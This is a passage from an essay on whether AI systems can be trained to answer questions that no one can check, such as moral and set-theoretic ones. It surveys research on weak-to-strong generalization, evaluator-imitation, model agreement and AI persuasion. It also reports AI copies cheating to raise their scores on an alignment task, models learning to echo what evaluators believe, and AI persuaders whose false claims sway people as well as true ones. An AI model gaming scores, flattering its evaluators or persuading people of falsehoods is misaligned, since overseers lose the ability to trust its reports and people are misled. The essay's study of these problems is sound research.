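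An accurate system can't answer yes, because that would make the answer false. So the program stops. Anyone who assumes the system is accurate can prove this in a few lines, although the system can never give the right answer. The argument needs an exact definition of halting and a program that refers to the system's answer. "Is it wrong to eat meat?" involves neither. It is also a single question, and if it has a correct answer, a program that prints that answer gets it right.

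An answer to an undecidable question need not be a hallucination, which Kalai and colleagues define as a plausible falsehood. In Panigrahy and Sharan's example, the system can't determine whether the program halts, but it does halt. Goodstein's theorem is undecidable in Peano arithmetic, but a model that calls it true is correct. If there is a fact about whether average utilitarianism is true, a model that answers "yes" or "no" may be right by luck. If there is no such fact, the model is wrong to present either answer as fact.

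## Experiments that hide the answers from the trainer

Nobody can mark a model's answer about average utilitarianism right or wrong. Researchers can imitate this by taking questions whose answers they know and keeping those answers out of the training. They train the model on a worse model's answers, on the answers to easier questions, or on no answers at all. They then score it against the true answers to see whether it became more accurate than its feedback.

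### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had small language models teach much larger ones, as a stand-in for people teaching models that know more than they do. They first trained a small model on correct answers. They then used its predictions on new questions, mistakes included, to train a large one. To find out how well the large model could do, they also trained a copy of it on the correct answers. They measured the result as

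performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the copy's score. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would recover none of it.

Students almost always did better than their teachers. Across 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2. When predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

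A student can outdo its teacher because pretraining has already taught it a great deal, so the labels mainly have to indicate what the task is. But the student can also learn the teacher's mistakes. In the preference task, when the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. A trainer who didn't know the true answers could not tell when to stop training.

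Burns and colleagues reduced this problem by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method helps when the student's opinion is better than the teacher's. If the student's opinion on a question is unrelated to the truth, this training would only make it surer of the answer it already favoured.

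Later work has tried to filter out the teacher's mistakes. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a network that uses the teacher's internal activations to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct, so the student can learn from only those. Training this network presumably requires some labels that someone has already checked. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors and concludes that the teacher must be accurate and well calibrated.

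The highest recovery came when AI systems did the research. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving existing methods for a pair of small Qwen models and recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of Claude then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the nine copies had access to an evaluation server and that the gain vanished in production. In a technical post, Anthropic also admits that the copies sometimes raised their scores by cheating in unexpected ways.

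The student models in this contest never trained on the correct answers, but scores computed from those answers guided the search for a method. Nobody could search this way for a method of finding out whether the continuum hypothesis is true, because no server could return a score.

### From easy questions to hard ones

People can often check answers to easy questions when they can't check answers to hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) tested whether training on easy questions is enough, using questions that ranged from third-grade science to college level. Models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

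Other results are less encouraging. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), a model that learned to write solutions to mathematics problems did worse when it moved from easy problems to hard ones, or from hard to easy. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) also found only limited transfer in both directions. The studies may disagree partly because they define "hard" differently. The 2024 study of easy training data relied mostly on human measures such as school grade, while *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* used measures based on models. Human measures can rate a college-level question as hard even when a model answers it easily, and such a question is a weak test of generalization to hard problems.

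Training sometimes transfers to a surprisingly different task. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 50% for chance. The larger model therefore seems to represent something that false arithmetic and malicious commands have in common, but finding this out required labelled commands to test the probe on.

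### Finding answers by consistency

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used no answers. Their method looks for a set of true/false labels with few contradictions, in which a pretrained model can predict each label from the others.

One example uses two pairs of opposing claims. The first pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the second is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, four sets of labels are possible, and consistency alone can't determine which is right. But a model trained on a lot of human writing finds some sets much more predictable than others, because it predicts that someone who thinks honesty is more harmless will think the same of writing correct code.

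The score of a set of labels is

α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels, each given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets how much predictability counts. There are far too many sets to try them all. The search therefore starts from about eight random labels and repeatedly picks a question, gives it the label the model finds most likely, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the score rises. Finally, Wen and colleagues train the model on the labels it has found.

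This worked almost as well as training on the correct answers. The model correctly judged 77.0% of solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% for a model trained on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. When asked which of two blog posts a man had written, the model was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people.

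*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that methods like this one are only partly unsupervised, because the search uses no labels but relies on what the model learned in pretraining. Wen and colleagues tested a case where pretraining offers no help. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model to find the better poems without telling it this definition. The model did no better than chance.

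A less obvious failure occurs when another pattern is more salient in the model than truth. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence to mathematics problems in which a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points, whether they used no labels or only labels from easy questions. They also tested the methods on statements from a political fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

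Set theory would offer many patterns of this kind. Someone who thinks that every set belongs to Gödel's L will also accept the continuum hypothesis, and someone who accepts Martin's Maximum<sup>++</sup> will reject it. Each package of views is consistent as far as anyone knows, and each view in it makes the others easy to predict. The search would probably return whichever package the model can predict better from its training text, so the result would be evidence about schools of thought among set theorists.

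### Borrowing calibration from a weaker model

The methods so far try to improve a model's answers, but Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, try to improve its probabilities. They use a second model that knows less but is better calibrated.

Suppose two models estimate the chance that each of many investments will double in value. The stronger model gives 10% to half of them and 70% to the other half, which averages 40%. The weaker model always gives 50%, and we know it is calibrated. So half of the investments must double, and the stronger model's estimates are too low on average.

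The method removes the conflict by changing the stronger model's probabilities as little as possible. If we measure the change by squared distance, the estimates move to 20% and 80%. This lowers the expected squared error by exactly 0.01 for any true frequencies in the two groups that average 50%. Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement of this kind exists if and only if the two models' probabilities could not both be calibrated.

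The method was tested on 8-billion-parameter models from three families. In each family, the stronger model had been trained as an assistant, and the weaker one was the same model before that training, which usually makes models more accurate but overconfident. For Qwen3 on a broad knowledge test, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 12.7 to 3.5 percentage points, while accuracy stayed at about 82.5%. For Llama 3.1, the gap fell from 25.3 to 13.4 points, a proportionally smaller drop.

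The method never uses the answers, but it assumes that the weaker model is calibrated on these questions. Kong and colleagues also prove a version that requires only rough calibration, but the guaranteed improvement shrinks as the calibration error grows and can disappear. A few questions with known answers are enough to check the weaker model's calibration on a multiple-choice test, but no such check is possible for disputed axioms or moral theories. A pretrained model's probabilities on those subjects are calibrated to what people write, so using that model as the reference would pull the stronger model towards prevailing opinion.

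A reference can also be calibrated by construction. In one control, Kong and colleagues shuffled the options of each question and used a reference that gave every option the same probability, which helped much less. If every undecidable sentence is either true or false, we could do something similar by flipping a coin to decide whether to ask about each sentence or its negation. On average, half of the resulting claims would be true, so a reference that always gave 50% would be calibrated even if nobody ever learned which claims were true. But it could only correct a model whose credences in a sentence and its negation don't, on average, add up to 100%.

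### Rewards from checkable mathematics

Developers now do much of their reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. If this taught models to think better in general, it might also improve their judgment on questions that no program can check. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared this training with the usual alternative, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each reply. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts with each method.

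Rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 71.6% to 79.8%, and on a programming test from 58.5% to 82.9%, although its training included almost no programming. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of replies to open-ended requests, rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. But training on ordinary conversations, with the reward model scoring the replies, raised the AlpacaEval score to 61.2% and the mathematics score to 79.2% without using any correct answers. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects reached only 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

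So some of the benefit of checkable rewards carries over to open-ended tasks, but it levels off early. Some of the rise from 4.3% may also come from learning to reply to requests at all, because the original model had only been trained to continue text.

AlpacaEval also doesn't measure truth. A language model judges which of two replies is better, and a reply about average utilitarianism could win by being clear and balanced, regardless of which moral theory is right. The experiment therefore shows how far training on mathematics produces replies that the judge prefers. Testing whether such training makes a model's moral or philosophical beliefs more accurate would require a way to score the accuracy of those beliefs.

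### Truth and what the evaluator would believe

Even perfect feedback leaves it open what a model has learned. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a model that learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, from labels supplied by a human engineer. It could learn either of two rules:

- say whether the code is correct;
- say whether the engineer would think it is correct.

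Suppose the engineer judges all 1,000 training examples correctly, so both rules match every label. Later the model is given 100 pieces of code with subtle faults, 40 of which the engineer would miss. The truth rule gets all 100 right, and the evaluator rule gets 60 right.

No training score could have revealed the difference. If we gave each rule a credence of 50% before training, we should still give each 50% afterwards, because both rules predicted every label with certainty. Another million correctly labelled examples wouldn't help if the engineer would have judged all of them correctly.

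The situation is worse if the engineer makes mistakes during training. Suppose the engineer wrongly approves 20 of the 1,000 examples, all because of the same kind of fault. The truth rule now matches 980 of the labels and the evaluator rule matches all 1,000, so training favours the evaluator rule. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern that can be learned, every model that gets the best possible score imitates the evaluator.

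The paper's main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If a training method doesn't distinguish between models that do equally well in training, it may produce one that imitates the evaluator. The theorem doesn't show that this outcome is likely, only that no such method can rule it out.

If a model follows the evaluator rule when writing code, the code may eventually crash and reveal this. No such test will ever reveal it in a model that gives a competent set theorist's opinion of the continuum hypothesis or a thoughtful philosopher's opinion of average utilitarianism, so these are the purest cases of spurious generalization.

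### What might separate the two rules

Both rules fit the training data equally well, so any reason to expect a model to learn one rather than the other must come from elsewhere. One possible reason is that the truth rule is simpler, since a model only has to understand code to follow it, while the evaluator rule also requires understanding the engineer's blind spots. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and suggests that this may be why students correct some of their teachers' mistakes.

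Burns and colleagues found some support for this. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. But the teachers were small language models, whose mistakes may be unnatural and hard to imitate. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably understand very well how people think, which would make human mistakes easier to copy. Harris and colleagues add that some bad rules are extremely simple, such as agreeing with the user. On moral questions, "say what thoughtful people say" may well be the simplest rule for a model that has learned from human writing.

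The theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers only methods that depend on a model's behaviour, so it leaves open whether a probe of the model's internals could find what the model treats as true. But someone has to train or choose the probe using cases with known answers. If evaluators also get those cases right, a probe for truth and a probe for what evaluators believe will give the same readings on them.

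The most direct evidence comes from cases where the evaluators are known to be wrong. If developers find the engineer's 20 mistakes and correct the labels, the truth rule matches all 1,000 labels and the evaluator rule only 980. Wen and colleagues' results are evidence of this kind. A model that repeated what most people believe would do badly on TruthfulQA, and one that imitated human judges of the blog posts would get about 60% right instead of 80%. But in both cases the model could have learned the better answer from its training text. On TruthfulQA, it may only have learned to agree with careful writers instead of careless ones.

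Correcting known mistakes replaces one evaluator with a better one. The rule "say what an engineer who knows about these 20 faults would believe" also matches all 1,000 corrected labels, but still fails on faults that nobody has discovered.

Harris and colleagues try to use even uncorrected mistakes by telling the model how unreliable its evaluator is. Their model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one. If the rewards for accepting were spread evenly over this range, accepting a wrong answer earned the same on average as rejecting it.

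Harris and colleagues added a number to each prompt indicating how easily the evaluator could be swayed. They then tested the model with this number set to zero, lower than any value used in training. On average, it wrongly agreed with the user in 21.6% of cases, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these numbers. Results varied widely across the nine training runs, and the method largely failed in three of them.

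This shows that a model can sometimes extrapolate from flawed evaluators to a better one. One could similarly ask it what a perfect evaluator would believe about the axiom of choice. In the addition task, however, the model could work out the sum itself and give that answer when flattery no longer worked.

### Hidden answers and missing answers

In all these experiments, the answers existed but were left out of the training signal. The sums had definite results, and the blog posts contained clues to who had written them. Often the model had also read the answers, or very similar ones, in pretraining. Burns and colleagues list this as a weakness of their design, since knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to draw out of a model. Success in these tests shows that a method can draw out knowledge that a model already has or can work out, but it gives little reason to expect the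 method to work where there may be no such knowledge.

Even a perfectly honest model would not solve this problem. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct and honest if it reports what the model considers most probable. They prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable model with enough information. Without enough information, an honest answer is only the model's best guess. We could learn from an honest answer about the continuum hypothesis whether the model considers it more likely true or false, but not whether anything connects that judgment to the facts. Friedl and colleagues also assume that every question asks for the value of some definite variable in the world, and Feferman would deny that a question about the continuum hypothesis does.

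Canavan and colleagues came closest to testing questions without answers. They mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political claims about what is right or good, and had each method score every item for truth. They wanted extreme scores for the mathematics and middling ones for the politics, so they measured how much of the total variation in the scores came from the mathematics. A method equally confident about both subjects would get about 50%, and one that gave every political claim the same middling score would get close to 100%. No method that worked without labels, or with labels only from easy questions, reached 60%. These methods were about as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics, even though some were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

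Canavan and colleagues could count this as overconfidence only by deciding in advance that such claims deserve a middling score. Someone who believes in moral facts might think a few of the claims are plainly true and deserve a high score.

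## Choosing an AI by its record and asking it what cannot be checked

If no training signal can reward right answers to a question, people could look for a reasoner they have other grounds to trust. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested doing this by finding out which rules of reasoning work best on checkable questions, then applying those rules to philosophy.

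### Shulman's proposal

Developers can already write rules for an AI in ordinary language and have a second AI judge whether the first one's answers follow them. Shulman would do this with rules of good reasoning, such as asking whether you would accept the same evidence if it favoured the other political side, or stating a hypothesis before looking at the data.

Rules like these can make a large difference in science. Shulman says that in some leading journals, only about half of the results hold up when other researchers repeat the study. For a "Registered Report", a journal accepts a study based on its plan and publishes the results whatever they are. Results from Registered Reports seem to hold up about as often as their statistics imply.

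Researchers would give questions with known answers to AIs that follow different rules, and keep the rules that work best. They would also train an AI to deceive people while appearing to follow the rules, to see whether any lies go undetected. Shulman thinks extending the surviving rules to harder topics would probably work far better than the way people reason about those topics now.

Bentham's Bulldog, who calls this "the Carl plan", imagines a contest between several superintelligent AIs that differ in how much they trust intuitions, how much they value simplicity, and whether they give more weight to particular cases or to general principles. People would then ask their moral questions to whichever AI did best at mathematics, science and forecasting, or to a mixture of the best ones. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, at least in principle, create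 AIs able to answer important moral questions correctly.

Shulman wants the set of rules to be as small as possible, because a petabyte of "rules" could list the answer to every test question. Suppose researchers try 1,000 sets of rules on 200 independent questions. A set that is right only 90% of the time has a 0.9<sup>200</sup> chance, or about 7 in ten billion, of getting all 200 right. Even if all 1,000 sets were this unreliable, the chance that any would get a perfect score would be less than one in a million. But if the rules can fill a petabyte, there are so many possible sets that some will match any list of answers.

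The calculation only covers new questions of the same kind as the 200. Shulman therefore suggests testing the rules on questions that once looked as hard and abstract as philosophy does now. For example, a test could check whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1900 would predict quantum mechanics. Such tests are scarce because there has been only one history. As Shulman points out, an AI corrected on quantum mechanics has also learned something about whether nuclear weapons are possible, so that question is no longer a fair test.

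### Stars beyond the horizon

The proposal is plausible partly because people already seem to know things that they can't check. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of stars that we believe still exist, though they are so far away that we can no longer observe them. We also believe that the universe is billions of years old, and did not appear five minutes ago with all the signs of a longer past. Our ability to form such beliefs is only a by-product of evolution, whereas a contest in mathematics, science and forecasting would select for good reasoning much more directly.

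A reader of the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, objected that we believe in the distant stars because of physics. The horizon is the limit beyond which light cannot reach us, and it is in a different place for every observer, so we are beyond the horizon of an astronomer near one of those stars. A theory on which stars vanish when they cross *our* horizon would fit everything we have seen, but it would need an extra clause about us.

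The objection makes the example more useful to Shulman. The rule "don't add a clause that no observation calls for" has a long record on checkable questions, and it gives a clear answer about the stars. But the objection also shows how much this belief depends on a theory that physicists have tested in many other ways. No theory with a comparable record implies that average utilitarianism is true or that it is false. The reader thought that ethics advances through observation too, but did not say which observations would count for or against a moral theory.

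### Two rules with the same score

Suppose two AIs differ in only one rule. When a simple general principle conflicts with a strong intuition about a particular case, one follows the principle and the other follows the intuition. Both follow the data whenever the data are decisive.

We give them 1,000 checkable questions. The data determine the answers to 980 of these, and both AIs get them right. In 16 of the other 20, the principle and the intuition favour the same answer, so the AIs agree again. They disagree on the last four and each is right twice, so their scores are identical.

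Now we ask both AIs about average utilitarianism. Imagine a world of ten miserable people, each with a welfare of −100. Adding ten more people, each with a welfare of −90, raises the average to −95, so it is an improvement according to average utilitarianism. Most people have a strong intuition that adding ten miserable lives makes the world worse. The AI that trusts principles may accept the theory anyway, while the AI that trusts intuitions rejects it, and their records give us no reason to prefer either answer.

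A small difference in their scores wouldn't help much, because only four of the test's 1,000 questions bear on the rule that matters here. Even if neither rule is better, four disagreements will split 3–1 or 4–0 more than 60% of the time.

A longer test can break this tie. If following the principle is right in 60% of conflicts, researchers would need about 200 conflicts to have a good chance of noticing this. Four in every thousand questions produce a conflict, so the test would need about 50,000 questions, which AIs could easily answer.

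A third AI follows principles in science and intuitions in ethics. By design, it gives the same answer as the first AI to every checkable question, so no test of this kind can break the tie between them. Shulman's preference for few and simple rules counts against the third AI, since it needs an extra clause, as the theory of the vanishing stars does. But someone who thinks we learn about physics from experiments and about morality from intuitions will say the clause describes a real difference between the two subjects.

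Bentham's Bulldog admits that good reasoning in checkable subjects may mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data, while good reasoning in ethics may also require starting from the right intuitions. An AI that started with the values of Street's imagined social insects could win every contest in mathematics and forecasting. Further reflection would make its moral views more consistent, but they would still reflect the insects' values.

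In the discussion on Forethought's site, one reader suggested adding moral questions whose answers we are already confident of. This would exclude an AI that approved of slavery, but an AI trained on human writing will usually know what answer people expect. Another reader thought we should also ask whether the AI's rules seem plausible in themselves, and adjust for the ways philosophy differs from checkable subjects. That seems right, but we would have to rely on our own philosophical judgment, which the contest was supposed to improve on.

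### A test with philosophical arguments

Shulman's proposal assumes that skill at checkable questions brings skill at philosophy. The experiments on training with checkable mathematics measured how much that training improved a model's replies in general. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) looked at philosophy more directly in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, which contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. People with expertise in these subjects rated each critique. Supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can often agree that an objection to it is central or beside the point, even though nobody can say for certain whether utilitarianism is true.

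One of the texts offers a proof that we can derive what someone ought to do from plain facts:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, and the three raters scored the critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1. A better critique is that the second premise implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. The raters scored that one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique 0.9 and called it "devastating".

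Cooper and colleagues scored models by how often they ranked two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs that the human rater had rated far apart. Random ratings scored 0.173 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.158. GPT-5 scored 0.080, the best result among the models they tested from 2025 and earlier. Models that are better at other tasks were generally better at this one too.

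Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's score improved from 0.090 to 0.086, and Claude Sonnet 4's worsened from 0.098 to 0.112, but both changes are small compared with the uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

The ranking of models is encouraging for Shulman, but the result about reasoning is not, because that training is the closest existing thing to selecting a way of thinking by its success on checkable questions. Neither result is very strong evidence, because one person, Emery Cooper, supplied most of the ratings, and some models may have judged the critiques partly by style, since the models' critiques were mostly weak and the researchers' long ones were mostly strong.

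### Is philosophy like science?

Wei Dai, who devised the story of the aliens' box, thinks it would be suspicious if the same methods happened to work for both science and philosophy. We have a fairly good idea of what makes scientific reasoning work. We also have imperfect formal models of learning from data (Solomonoff's prior) and of mathematics (logic and set theory), but nothing similar for philosophy. Dai argues that this lack is why philosophy progresses more slowly and why it is harder to make AIs good at it.

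Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* describes an AI that uses Solomonoff's prior. Such an AI, if anyone could build one, would be extremely good at prediction and would probably win Shulman's contest. But it could never conclude that its prior was wrong, as Dai thinks it is, because it takes the prior for granted in all its reasoning. The prior excludes halting oracles from the start, so even an AI that won the contest could not consider whether to believe in one, as a person can.

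The 2026 post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* summarises the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is one more science. In his view, philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and theoretical physics may be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. Philosophers also make progress as other scientists do, through small contributions by thousands of people rather than a few great leaps. If he is right, an AI that can do mathematics and science should also be able to do philosophy, and many copies could work on separate parts of a problem. The post considers Dai's view more likely.

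A reader of the post replied that philosophy is distinctive in how easily people get stuck in wrong answers. Errors in mathematics usually show up as contradictions, and errors in science as failed experiments, but a mistaken philosophical view may never be exposed.

Shulman's proposal could fail even if Williamson is right about the methods. Set theorists study the continuum hypothesis with the same methods they use for every other question in set theory, and those methods have produced excellent arguments on both sides. So even if an AI did philosophy with the methods of science, we would still need to ask whether those methods can answer a particular question.

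### Capability and disposition

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that the answers to some of these questions may depend on the people asking. He describes much of philosophy as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. We learn what "honest" or "cruel" means from everyday examples, then have to decide whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments. Carlsmith doubts there is a single correct way to extend our moral practices to the pigs. We may still care a great deal that an AI extends them in a way we would endorse on reflection, because that way would be our own.

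Carlsmith therefore distinguishes an AI's capability to do philosophy in ways humans would endorse from its disposition to do so. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability, since a superintelligence would know better than we do how we would extend our concepts. Getting an AI to use that knowledge is harder. Alien scientists would probably develop much the same physics as ours, but they might extend the concept of cruelty quite differently.

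Two AIs could also tie in a contest that scores only true predictions if they were equally good at forecasting elections, proving theorems and predicting what people would say about the pigs. But when asked for their own verdicts, one might extend our moral concepts as we would, and the other might extend them differently.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if moral truth depends on human attitudes, it would be easier for an AI to find, because we can verify what people would value in other circumstances. We can do this for some circumstances, for example by telling people more about how pigs live and asking them again. But nobody can observe what people would think after a thousand years of reflection, and Carlsmith points out that different people might reflect in different ways and reach different conclusions. An AI would first have to decide whose reflection counts, which is also a philosophical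 question.

Carlsmith does not conclude that we must solve philosophy before building advanced AI. Most philosophical mistakes are not catastrophic, and an AI that is unsure can often ask people what they think. He would train AIs on good examples of people extending a concept to a new case, and study how the AIs reflect when free to do so. But he admits that ethics lacks the feedback available in forecasting, where researchers can at least grade near-term predictions. In ethics, they can observe that people have come to agree, but not whether the agreement is correct.

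### Agreement between models

If we can't check one AI's answer, we might ask several AIs and trust them where they agree. Shulman compares this to geology. Scientists of all religions agree on roughly when the dinosaurs lived, even though their religions have incompatible stories about how the world began. AIs trained to be accurate by people of different countries and political parties might agree in the same way, and their agreement would impress even someone who couldn't follow the details.

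How much agreement is worth depends on whether the AIs make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two models both accept a false claim as

p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ × √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)),

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities that each model accepts it, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0. If the two models are equally reliable and always make the same mistakes, ρ is 1.

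Suppose that half of the claims are true and that each model is right about 70% of them, whether they are true or false. When one model accepts a claim, the claim is true 70% of the time. When two models with independent errors both accept it, it is true 84% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues compared open models using probes of their activations. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With those correlations, the 84% in the example falls to 77% for two models from the same family and 79% for two from different families, so choosing the second model from a different family helps very little. In their data, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly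 worse than pairs from the same family.

Polling more models adds less evidence than one would expect. If nine independent models, each right 70% of the time, all accepted a claim, its odds would rise from even to about 2,000 to 1. But Gorbett and colleagues cite an estimate that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much information as two independent votes, which would raise the odds to about 5 to 1.

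Errors are also more correlated among the best models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate pairs did this more often, even when the two models came from different companies. So a contest that selects the most accurate AIs will tend to select ones that share their remaining mistakes.

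Models can also be confident in the mistakes they share. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and several Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions, and all got the same six wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both were usually confident in it. The sample is small, and some of those questions may be faulty.

All these figures come from questions with answer keys. Without a key, researchers can still catch some shared errors by asking about opposite claims. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, they share a mistake. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. Two models that accept the continuum hypothesis and reject its negation might be making this kind of mistake, and nobody could tell.

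Geologists' agreement is strong evidence because many of them grew up with reasons to disagree and changed their minds after studying the rocks. AIs that learned from much the same writing would probably agree anyway. Their agreement would mean more if they had been trained towards different views. For example, developers could train one model only on the work of set theorists who favour Gödel's L, and another only on the work of those who favour Martin's Maximum<sup>++</sup>. If further reasoning led both to the same view of the continuum hypothesis, at least one would have abandoned what it was taught, and it would be worth finding out why.

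### A ladder of judges

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes to improve AIs in small steps. Human philosophers would grade AIs on how well they reason, and developers would use the grades to train AIs that are slightly better at philosophy than the graders. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. This requires each judge to recognise philosophy that is better than its own. Most philosophers can see how good Derek Parfit's books are, even though they could not have written them.

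A reader on Forethought's site doubted that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. In mathematics, checking each step of a proof usually takes less ingenuity than finding the proof. But a philosophical argument may fail because of an objection nobody has thought of yet. A judge who can't think of the objection will overrate the argument, so judging philosophy well may take much the same ability as doing it well.

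Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted mistakes it shared with them, and it underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own were wrong. If each generation of models graded the next, a judge like this would penalise the newer models for the improvements people wanted.

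Bentham's Bulldog would avoid this by having judges grade the reasoning rather than the conclusion. That should help, though the high mark for the mistaken critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument shows that models can misjudge reasoning too. Small risks also add up. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, the chance that those standards last 20 generations is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. If all the judges share a bias, every step will reinforce it. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ladder might never lead to one answer, because the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian may be equally good philosophers.

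### Reasons, credences and persuasion

People could ask an AI for a credence and the reasons for it, instead of just an answer. Shulman observes that when the evidence supports a credence of 70%, people with an interest in the matter tend to act as if it were 100% or 0%, so an unbiased number would be an improvement. Good calibration on checkable questions does not guarantee that an AI's credences mean much on questions that cannot be checked. The reasons may be more useful, because people can examine them. If an AI rejects average utilitarianism because of the world with ten extra miserable people, anyone can check the arithmetic and see that the rest of the argument depends on an intuition.

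But explanations can also persuade people of things that aren't true. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AIs and people tried to change others' minds about British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the AIs by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

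The AIs' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they gave. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Listeners' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

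If an AI could convince 48% of a claim's opponents whether the claim was true or false, then by Schwarz's condition on evidence, your being convinced would be no evidence for the claim. You could look up the answer afterwards if the question were checkable, but if the question were whether average utilitarianism is correct, you would have only the feeling of having heard a good argument.

The experiment does not show that every AI explanation is like this. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AIs to persuade, whereas Shulman has in mind AIs that people have tested for honesty. Much of the effect also wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who took a follow-up survey five to ten months later. But an AI can learn to persuade without being instructed to if its training rewarded explanations that people found convincing.

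Researchers could measure the problem for a particular question by having the same AI argue for average utilitarianism to one group of philosophers and against it to another. If both groups moved equally far towards the position they heard, their agreement with it would be little evidence of which position is right. Keeping the arguments short and written, and allowing time to reply, would at least remove the advantage the AIs gained from speed and volume.

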